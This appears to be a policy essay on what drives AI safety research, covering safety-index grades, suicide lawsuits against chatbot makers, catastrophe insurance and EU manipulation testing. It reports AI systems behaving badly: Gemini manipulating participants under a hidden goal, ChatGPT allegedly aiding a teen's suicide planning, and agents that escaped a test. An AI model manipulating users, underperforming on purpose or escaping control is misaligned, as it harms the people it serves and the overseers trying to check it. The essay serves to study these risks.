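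For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas. The table compares the results with the two previous editions, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from July of that year. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

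| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
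| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

In the first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. Most companies graded in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions improved slightly, but the indicators also changed. The 2026 edition added an indicator on major safety incidents, which may have contributed to the fall in xAI's grade. Reviewers cited the Grok images under current harms, where xAI got an F.

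The grades haven't stopped companies from abandoning promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. A company that mainly wants to rank above its rivals loses little by breaking a promise if they break theirs too.

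### Looking for research behind a grade

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark also took the greater participation as a sign that companies care. But answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company may answer only to improve its grade.

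No company seems to have publicly credited a grade with prompting research. The closest example is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy, and it did so after press reports about restrictive clauses. A year later Anthropic had published one too. The index may have helped, but other campaigners were asking for the same thing.

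The grades did not prompt one kind of research, the human uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. For example, they might compare novices who plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Such trials were already a grading indicator in December 2025, but seven months later reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model chosen for grading. That may have been too little time to organise a trial, but it suggests that a poor grade isn't enough to produce expensive research quickly.

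One objection to relying on reputation is that it rewards companies for looking safe. A reviewer for the index raised the problem of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives although they differ little on the largest risks. The index also relies mostly on company disclosures, which the Future of Life Institute can't verify. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, about 4% of a company's overall grade would depend on its own technical safety research and about 17% on sharing information. Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions takes much less work than a research project. The institute's web page lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort".

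The grades also reflect the institute's views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Axios pointed out that several reviewers share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards.

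Even if grades mostly reward disclosure, the information may be useful to people with more power over a company. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) connected the results to how suppliers manage risk, but warned that the grades don't certify a model's safety in use. Researchers choosing an employer can compare companies' records, and legislators can cite the weakened promises as a reason for binding rules. Any research that followed would look like a response to buyers, recruitment or law, so the index's influence would be hard to detect. But there is little sign so far that the index has made companies in general more open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about AI models improved in 2024 but declined in 2025, when two editions of the safety index appeared.

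Concern for their reputation therefore seems most likely to make companies study harms that are visible, quick and easy to describe. A flattering answer fits in a screenshot, and nobody needs an expert to explain what is wrong with it. The Grok images were also easy to understand, and xAI acted within weeks although most victims weren't its customers. But when a company can satisfy its critics by blocking a feature, it may not need to do research. Emotional dependence is harder to turn into a scandal because it doesn't show in a single answer. Public pressure is even less likely to lead to an uplift trial, because few people outside the field would notice that a company hadn't run one.

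## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

In August 2025, a California couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Two months later, the company added emotional dependence to its standard release tests. Dozens of similar lawsuits have followed the couple's. Unlike a scandal, a lawsuit continues after press coverage fades, and the company may have to pay.

### The cases and what the companies did

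In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after forming an intense emotional relationship with one of the app's chatbots, according to the complaint. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the complaint blamed the product's design. Under strict product liability, unlike negligence, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful.

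Character Technologies replied that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability doesn't apply to services or ideas (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In May 2025 the judge let the case continue and treated the app as a product at that early stage. She also allowed claims against Google as a supplier of the technology. In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, the companies and Character.AI's two founders agreed to settle it and four others. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

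Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

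| Date | Courts and governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI says at GPT-5's launch that it is working on better tests for distress (7th), then lists planned safeguards (26th) |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies (11th) | OpenAI announces a 120-day plan (2nd) and later introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 (13th) | OpenAI updates ChatGPT (3rd) and publishes its study (27th); Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s (29th) |
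| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| January 2026 | *Garcia* settles; SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | A California court coordinates twelve cases against OpenAI | OpenAI announces tests that simulate long conversations |
| April–May 2026 | Families of school shooting victims sue OpenAI | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to connect warning signs across conversations |
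| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI on one day | |

Some later cases concern harm to people other than the user. In December 2025 the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of seven victims sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police about the alleged attacker. Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September, Bond reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

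The eight states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite as evidence the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a legal reason to do the safety research they promise, but they will also have a reason to avoid making such promises.

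Most of the cases are a long way from a decision. By December 1, 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 of them together, and the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. No court has ruled on what the companies should have tested, so they have so far responded to the risk of losing.

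### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide or self-harm, and conversations in which a user seems too attached to the chatbot. For each kind, OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad answers. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. OpenAI then compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models.

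| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in bad answers in real use, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in bad answers on hard cases, judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good answers on hard cases, graded automatically, earlier and updated GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

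OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, so 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people a week. But because the conversations are so rare, small detection errors can distort such estimates. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of that 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

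The automatic grades show the largest improvement. For psychosis and mania, bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two comparisons used different older models, so their results needn't match. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the automatic grades partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. The clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 answers are probably better evidence, although the clinicians were working with OpenAI. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and two people who each called half the answers bad at random would agree 50% of the time.

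None of these figures measures whether users were better off. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people over time, which is much harder than grading text. OpenAI already tested how new models handled suicide and self-harm, and the study led it to add emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard tests.

OpenAI's later work focused on danger that builds gradually. A question about medicine doses may be harmless by itself but alarming if the same user wrote about wanting to die the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry such warning signs from one conversation to the next. On difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the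 improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

OpenAI didn't publish the starting levels, which makes these results hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. If the May figure means 50% more safe responses, it must come from a harder test, because a model already at 95% has almost no room to improve.

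The tests are internal, so outsiders can't easily check the results. One of the new lawsuits describes a conversation on April 22, 2026, six months after the October update. According to the complaint, 15-year-old Mathias Habib told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental illness. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT missed an obvious warning sign, although one case can't show how often this happens.

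### Separating the lawsuits from the publicity

The research began before the Raines' lawsuit. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that the company was already working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. OpenAI also wrote in May 2026 that it had worked with mental-health experts for more than two years, which would mean it started before Garcia sued Character Technologies.

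The lawsuit probably sped up the work and made it more prominent. One week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised a "focused effort" to launch many improvements by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). More than 90 physicians were advising the company then, and by late October its network had grown to nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. OpenAI added the new tests to its standard set less than nine weeks after the lawsuit.

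It is harder to say whether OpenAI was reacting to the prospect of damages or to the news coverage, because the lawsuit and the coverage came on the same day. OpenAI published its list of planned safeguards within hours, which looks more like a response to bad publicity than a calculation about damages. The flattering update to GPT-4o that spring is a rough comparison. Public criticism was enough to make OpenAI promise tests for flattery, but emotional dependence became a standard test only after the Raines sued. This suggests that the lawsuit had some effect beyond that of the publicity, though a boy's death would have drawn far more attention than a flattering chatbot even without a lawsuit.

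OpenAI has kept producing new tests since the first headlines, as plaintiffs have filed more suits. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports on safety tests directly above news about the litigation, but says the company will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Anthropic, which is not a defendant in the cases described here, published results of its own tests on suicide and self-harm in December 2025. This partly supports OpenAI's claim, because it shows that a developer can do such research without being sued, but Anthropic may have been reacting to what was happening to OpenAI.

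The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Google's parent company and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The orders didn't require any new tests, but a company that had done none would have had to tell the agency so. They came nine days after OpenAI announced its 120-day plan, so they can't have prompted it, but they may have made it riskier to abandon.

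Character.AI's main response was to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. This may protect teenagers better than a new test would, but researchers learn little from it about how to make such chats safe. Character.AI and OpenAI also put more effort into estimating users' ages. When OpenAI isn't confident that a user is an adult, it gives them the teenage version of ChatGPT, though adults can prove their age. Age checks don't protect adult users, and these lawsuits involve many adults.

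### What California's law added

Senate Bill 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, but not ones that only do customer service. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services, and they must publish details of the procedure. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

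OpenAI was already doing much of this by the time the law took effect. Its October study mentions crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. The bill had been before the legislature since January 2025, so OpenAI may have been preparing for it, but the lawsuits and publicity explain these measures at least as well.

The law mainly added reporting requirements. From July 2027, operators must tell the state every year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. OpenAI published its 2025 estimates voluntarily and could stop at any time. The law also applies to small companion apps that nobody has sued or written about. However, the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because it may rise when a chatbot gets better at noticing distress or when more of its users are in distress.

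The law requires less research than OpenAI had already done. It doesn't require a test for psychosis or emotional reliance, a comparison between models, or a study of what happens to users afterwards. A company could comply even if its procedure works badly in long conversations.

The law also makes suing easier by letting an injured user claim at least $1,000 for each violation, even if the actual loss was smaller. This helps with harms like Air Canada's wrong answer about fares, which are usually too small to be worth a lawyer's time. A user who has only become a little lonelier would still need to show that the operator broke one of the law's specific rules.

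### Why lawsuits reached this harm

People are more likely to sue in these cases (a higher q in Shavell's model) because the harm is severe, the victim is identifiable, and the company can afford to pay. The conversation also leaves a written record, so a family may find on a phone exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, whereas someone who falls ill from polluted air may never learn which factory was responsible.

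A record of the conversation doesn't prove what caused a death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that negligence claims depend on causation, and a company can argue that a troubled user would have died anyway. The Tumbler Ridge families must also connect their injuries to OpenAI's failure to call the police. Still, their lawsuits show that liability can pressure a company over harm to outsiders, even though ordinary buyers have little reason to do so.

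Liability works much worse when many people each suffer a little. Suppose a chatbot makes a million people slightly worse at writing, and each would pay $200 to undo the damage. The total harm is $200 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $200 or could prove that the chatbot was to blame. States can sue on behalf of everyone, and the October complaints mention harm to critical thinking. But their main examples are violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice, for which the evidence is much stronger.

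Other harms are almost impossible to trace. If somebody uses several models to plan an attack and deletes the conversations, investigators may never learn which answer mattered. A company can also make harm harder to prove by not studying it, since plaintiffs may use its research against it, as they have used social media companies' internal studies. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users may be too attached to ChatGPT could help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against making the estimate.

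### Damage larger than the company

Lawsuits also give a company too little reason to prevent damage that would exceed everything it owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, and a research programme costing $1 billion a year would halve it. The programme would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year (0.5% of $500 billion) but would save the company only $0.25 billion (0.5% of $50 billion). A company that cared only about its own money therefore wouldn't fund the programme, even though it is clearly worth doing.

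Larger companies have more to lose, but they can still be too small to pay for such a disaster. The $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 would cover about a quarter of it. State lawsuits are beginning to address more dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and California sued in November over agents that had escaped from a test. A penalty after a near miss could encourage safety research while the company can still pay, but someone has to detect the near miss first.

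### Insurance as a remedy

If companies had to insure against such disasters, an insurer would bear losses that the companies couldn't pay. Suppose the company in the example must buy $200 billion of cover, priced at the expected loss. The research programme would lower the annual premium by $1 billion and still save the company $0.25 billion on damage above the insured amount. The total saving of $1.25 billion is more than the programme costs, so the company would now pay for it.

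This works only if the insurer can tell that the research reduces the risk. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the company again saves just $0.25 billion and doesn't do the research. With full cover at a fixed premium, the company saves nothing. Economists call it moral hazard when insured people take less care because someone else will pay.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect customers, require them to pay part of any loss, charge careful ones less, or refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. In some industries, insurers have funded safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. In others, they have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. An insurer has most reason to fund research when it expects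 to pay for the accidents the research would prevent. It may lose the benefit of that research if its customers can easily move to a competitor.

Trout sees the greatest potential for this kind of private regulation in catastrophes that harm outsiders, but ordinary policies typically exclude those risks. Excluding them is sensible for an insurer, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and a single claim could bankrupt the company. Once an insurer has excluded a risk, it has no financial reason to study that risk.

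Trout therefore considers a law that would require a few leading developers to buy insurance specifically for catastrophes. The preferred insurer is a specialist without competitors, ideally a mutual owned by the insured companies. The law would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary. A shared insurer could also solve a problem with funding research, which is that competitors often benefit from one developer's safety methods without paying for them. The insurer would gain whenever any of the developers it covers became safer. Trout warns against a broader requirement that covers routine risks and lets companies choose almost any insurer.

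The proposal is promising, but nobody has tried it on AI developers, and Trout's employer sells AI insurance. The companies that a mutual insurer has to inspect would also own it, and they might all prefer low premiums to expensive tests. No insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed much of the economy. Within those limits, compulsory insurance could create demand for research that ordinary customers don't ask for. To set a fair premium, an insurer would want to know whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and it could demand a human uplift trial before covering the developer.

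## Manipulation tests under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice names four risks that they should always examine. One is harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing their ability to reason. Buyers are unlikely to ask for research on this risk, and a company that wants a sales chatbot may even prefer a persuasive one, so developers who study manipulation may be doing so because of the law.

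### Duties since 2025, fines since 2026

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread through the many products built on them. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would affect only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

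The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four duties these companies have had since August 2, 2025. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes trying to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models and computers against attackers.

The European Commission got its enforcement powers a year later, on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

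The Act doesn't specify which tests a company must run. Independent experts spent nine months writing a Code of Practice to fill that gap, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The safety chapter is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can choose not to sign the Code, but they must then show the Commission that they meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Those that sign get more legal certainty and less administrative work.

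The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

### How a company assesses a risk

The Code's four named risks are:

- **Weapons:** the model helps cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
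- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The AI Act has also banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. That ban is separate from the Code and doesn't require a developer to find out how well its model could manipulate people.

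Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. To identify the risk of manipulation, it writes scenarios, such as a political campaign that uses the chatbot to hold private conversations with millions of voters. To analyse the risk, it reads earlier studies and incident reports, tests the chatbot, works out how the scenario might unfold, and estimates how likely and how harmful it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

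Next, the company judges whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its results with risk levels it has defined itself. These levels must be measurable, at least one must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If the risk is too high, the company can't release the chatbot yet. The company might train the chatbot to refuse certain requests or limit who can use it, and then must assess the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

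Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains the tests, the results and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show officials only favorable examples. After the release, the company must keep monitoring the model.

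### OpenAI and Google DeepMind change their frameworks

Before the Code existed, several companies had published safety frameworks describing the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the version of April 15, 2025. The Code named harmful manipulation in July, and Google DeepMind added it to its own framework in a new version published on September 22. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gives the dates of both versions in a comparison of company frameworks with the Code.

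A doctor who convinces a patient with good evidence is persuading, while a salesperson who invents a deadline to stop a customer from thinking is manipulating. A company could reasonably decide that persuasion is too broad a category for a document about severe risks, but the Code gives its signatories less choice about whether to include manipulation.

### Testing Gemini on 10,101 people

Google DeepMind's test is the best-documented research by a signatory on this risk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India). The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

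In the finance experiment, American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of them then chatted with a version of Gemini that had secret instructions to promote one fund using specific manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a version that had the same secret goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this version not to deceive people or invent information. The remaining participants read cards with arguments that favoured one fund.

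Everyone then divided the money again. To see whether people would act on their new beliefs, the researchers offered them a $1 bonus, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. The funds were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

The other experiments were similar. In public policy, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In health, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups and supplements were also fictional.

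Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people and whether it succeeded. They measured attempts as the share of Gemini's replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and false urgency. They used a language model to count these replies, but only for public policy, because that was the only subject on which they had checked its judgements against human ones. They counted Gemini as successful if the people who talked to it changed their beliefs or acted on them more often than people who had read the cards.

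When the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. Without that instruction, the share was 8.8%. A hidden goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation, even when the researchers told Gemini not to deceive anyone.

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more often and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on donations | No clear difference |
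| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more often and led more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened existing beliefs more often, with no clear difference in reversed beliefs or staked bonuses |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences, but the other version strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did | Reversed more preferences, with no clear effect on actions |

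The public policy result is the most informative, because it is the only one with both measures. Gemini used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies when told to, but this had no clear effect on what participants believed or did. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, so these tactics may have backfired. They changed their beliefs more often in conversations where Gemini maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, however, and Gemini might have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting.

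Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict whether it succeeds. One AI model can count the manipulative phrases in another's answers overnight, but finding out whether those answers change people's minds takes thousands of participants. A company that is legally required to test its model could run only the phrase count and report a large improvement, even though the model influences people as much as before.

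Similarly, the study's measure of success can't separate participants who changed their minds because of a manipulative tactic from those who did so because of a good argument. The comparison with the cards is therefore mainly evidence that a conversation with a biased AI model can be more persuasive than biased reading material. The comparison between the two versions of Gemini is better evidence about manipulation, and it showed few differences.

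The experiments also cover only part of the risk named in the Code. Participants talked to Gemini one at a time, with a few dollars at stake. The researchers didn't test whether somebody could use Gemini to write propaganda, or how well it might influence a minister or a central banker, and they couldn't ethically cause serious harm. Results for participants in India differed from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a good result in one country may not hold in another.

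### How much the Code explains

Google DeepMind was studying manipulation before the Code existed. Canfer Akbulut and Seliem El-Sayed, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on the 2024 classification that the experiments' eight manipulative tactics came from. The choice of countries also suggests that the company didn't design the study mainly for European regulators. The AI Act asks developers to assess risks to the EU, but none of the 10,101 participants lived in an EU country.

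There is better evidence that the Code influenced how Google DeepMind used the research. The company added manipulation to its framework ten weeks after the Code appeared and seven weeks after the legal duties began. It published the first results in November 2025 as part of the Gemini 3 release. Akbulut and colleagues also discuss how the Code and the AI Act define manipulation, so they at least had the law in mind.

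But the experts wrote the Code in several rounds, with comments from AI companies. Google DeepMind could have prepared for the new duty well before July, or its earlier research could have helped put manipulation on the list. Most likely, the company would have studied manipulation anyway, and the Code encouraged it to make the subject a formal part of its release decisions.

OpenAI would be a better test of the Code's influence, because it dropped manipulation from its framework and then signed the Code, which requires companies to address it. If OpenAI has since started new research on manipulation, the legal duty is a plausible reason. Anthropic's case is closer to Google DeepMind's, because it had already published a study of its models' persuasiveness in April 2024.

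By signing, both companies committed to test a new model for manipulation before releasing it, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed. The public may not learn which tests they run, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI's published tests for flattery and emotional dependence came after a scandal and a lawsuit. They are related to manipulation but don't measure whether ChatGPT could change the beliefs of voters or officials, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI has resumed the work it dropped.

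### What public benchmarks can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can use to compare models. If existing benchmarks covered the Code's risks, companies could comply without much new research. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked this coverage in *Bench-2-CoP* by having a language model sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code.

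On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned invented facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could escape human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, three capabilities central to loss of control. The benchmarks cover subjects similar to those a bank would ask about for a customer-service chatbot.

The result is less surprising given that about 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. A multiple-choice exam can't reveal whether a model would copy itself to another computer, because it gives the model no opportunity to act. Prandi and colleagues also didn't include the safety tests that companies develop themselves. Their study therefore can't establish that companies neglect loss of control, but it does show that a company couldn't comply with the Code just by reporting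 its usual benchmark scores.

In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues published *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, an attempt to provide public evidence on the four named risks. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items chosen from 19 benchmarks. Because a model may have seen published questions during training, they reworded each item and also placed it in a simulated work situation with documents and earlier messages. The models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only the worst answer to each item counted, so an average can hide many unsafe answers.

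Manipulation was the lowest-scoring risk for seven of the nine developers. Anthropic scored 59.8 out of 100 on it and OpenAI 55.4. Google scored only 37.4, although it had published far more detailed research on the subject. This is weak evidence that Google studied the problem without fixing it. When a human checked a sample of the rewritten items, those about manipulation were the least likely to test the same harm as the original. The benchmarks also score a model's text, and Google DeepMind's own study gives reason to doubt that text alone predicts whether people will change their minds.

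The project's website lets people trace each score to the benchmarks behind it, which is more than most company reports offer. But when Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try it, only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent.

### Paperwork, easy tests and the state of the art

Critics often say that legal mandates produce paperwork, or tests that a company can easily pass. The Code gives some grounds for this criticism, because a company writes its own scenarios, defines its own risk levels, does much of the testing and decides whether its model has passed.

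Companies' voluntary frameworks are not encouraging either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so nobody could tell later whether they had kept their word. The law would have changed very little if companies sent the same documents to the AI Office under a new title.

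These scores measure companies' written promises, and some companies may do more than they promise. The standard was also demanding for such a young industry, but not impossible, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The main reply to the critics is that the Code requires "state-of-the-art" testing, which it defines as going beyond what companies already accept as best practice. The tests must be reproducible and resemble real use. Testers need expertise in the particular risk, and the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for testing most risks. They must try to bring out everything the model can do, including by testing a version with as few safeguards as possible and checking that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Qualified outsiders normally have to test the model too.

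A short questionnaire would not meet these requirements. Google DeepMind may have made the manipulation requirements stricter for every signatory by publishing its method. If another signatory only counts manipulative phrases, the AI Office can ask why it didn't measure the effect on people. The requirements could also discourage companies from publishing, since a company that reveals an expensive method may then have to use it for every new model.

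A company doesn't need outside testers if its new model is similar to one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified testers and couldn't find any. In a field with little research, even state-of-the-art methods may not be very good.

Comparing the Code with the companies' own frameworks helps to distinguish new work from existing work that has been renamed. The table's descriptions of the frameworks come from Stelling and colleagues, except for the one on manipulation.

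| Subject | Companies' own frameworks | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Usual categories | Same subjects, with stricter rules for testing |
| Manipulation | OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation in September | Every signatory must assess it |
| Loss of control | Mostly research plans instead of specific safeguards | Measurable risk levels, with safeguards for each level |
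| Unknown risks | Most companies scored near zero | Open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour |
| Changes to the framework | Some companies weakened commitments without a clear reason | A record of each change and the reason for it |

Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks are therefore mostly work that companies already did, though they may now do it more carefully. Several companies would probably have continued these tests without the Code. The largest addition seems to be the duty to look for unknown risks, which hardly any company had promised to do. This duty is also the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an official can check whether a company tested for manipulation much more easily than whether it searched well enough for a danger nobody has thought of.

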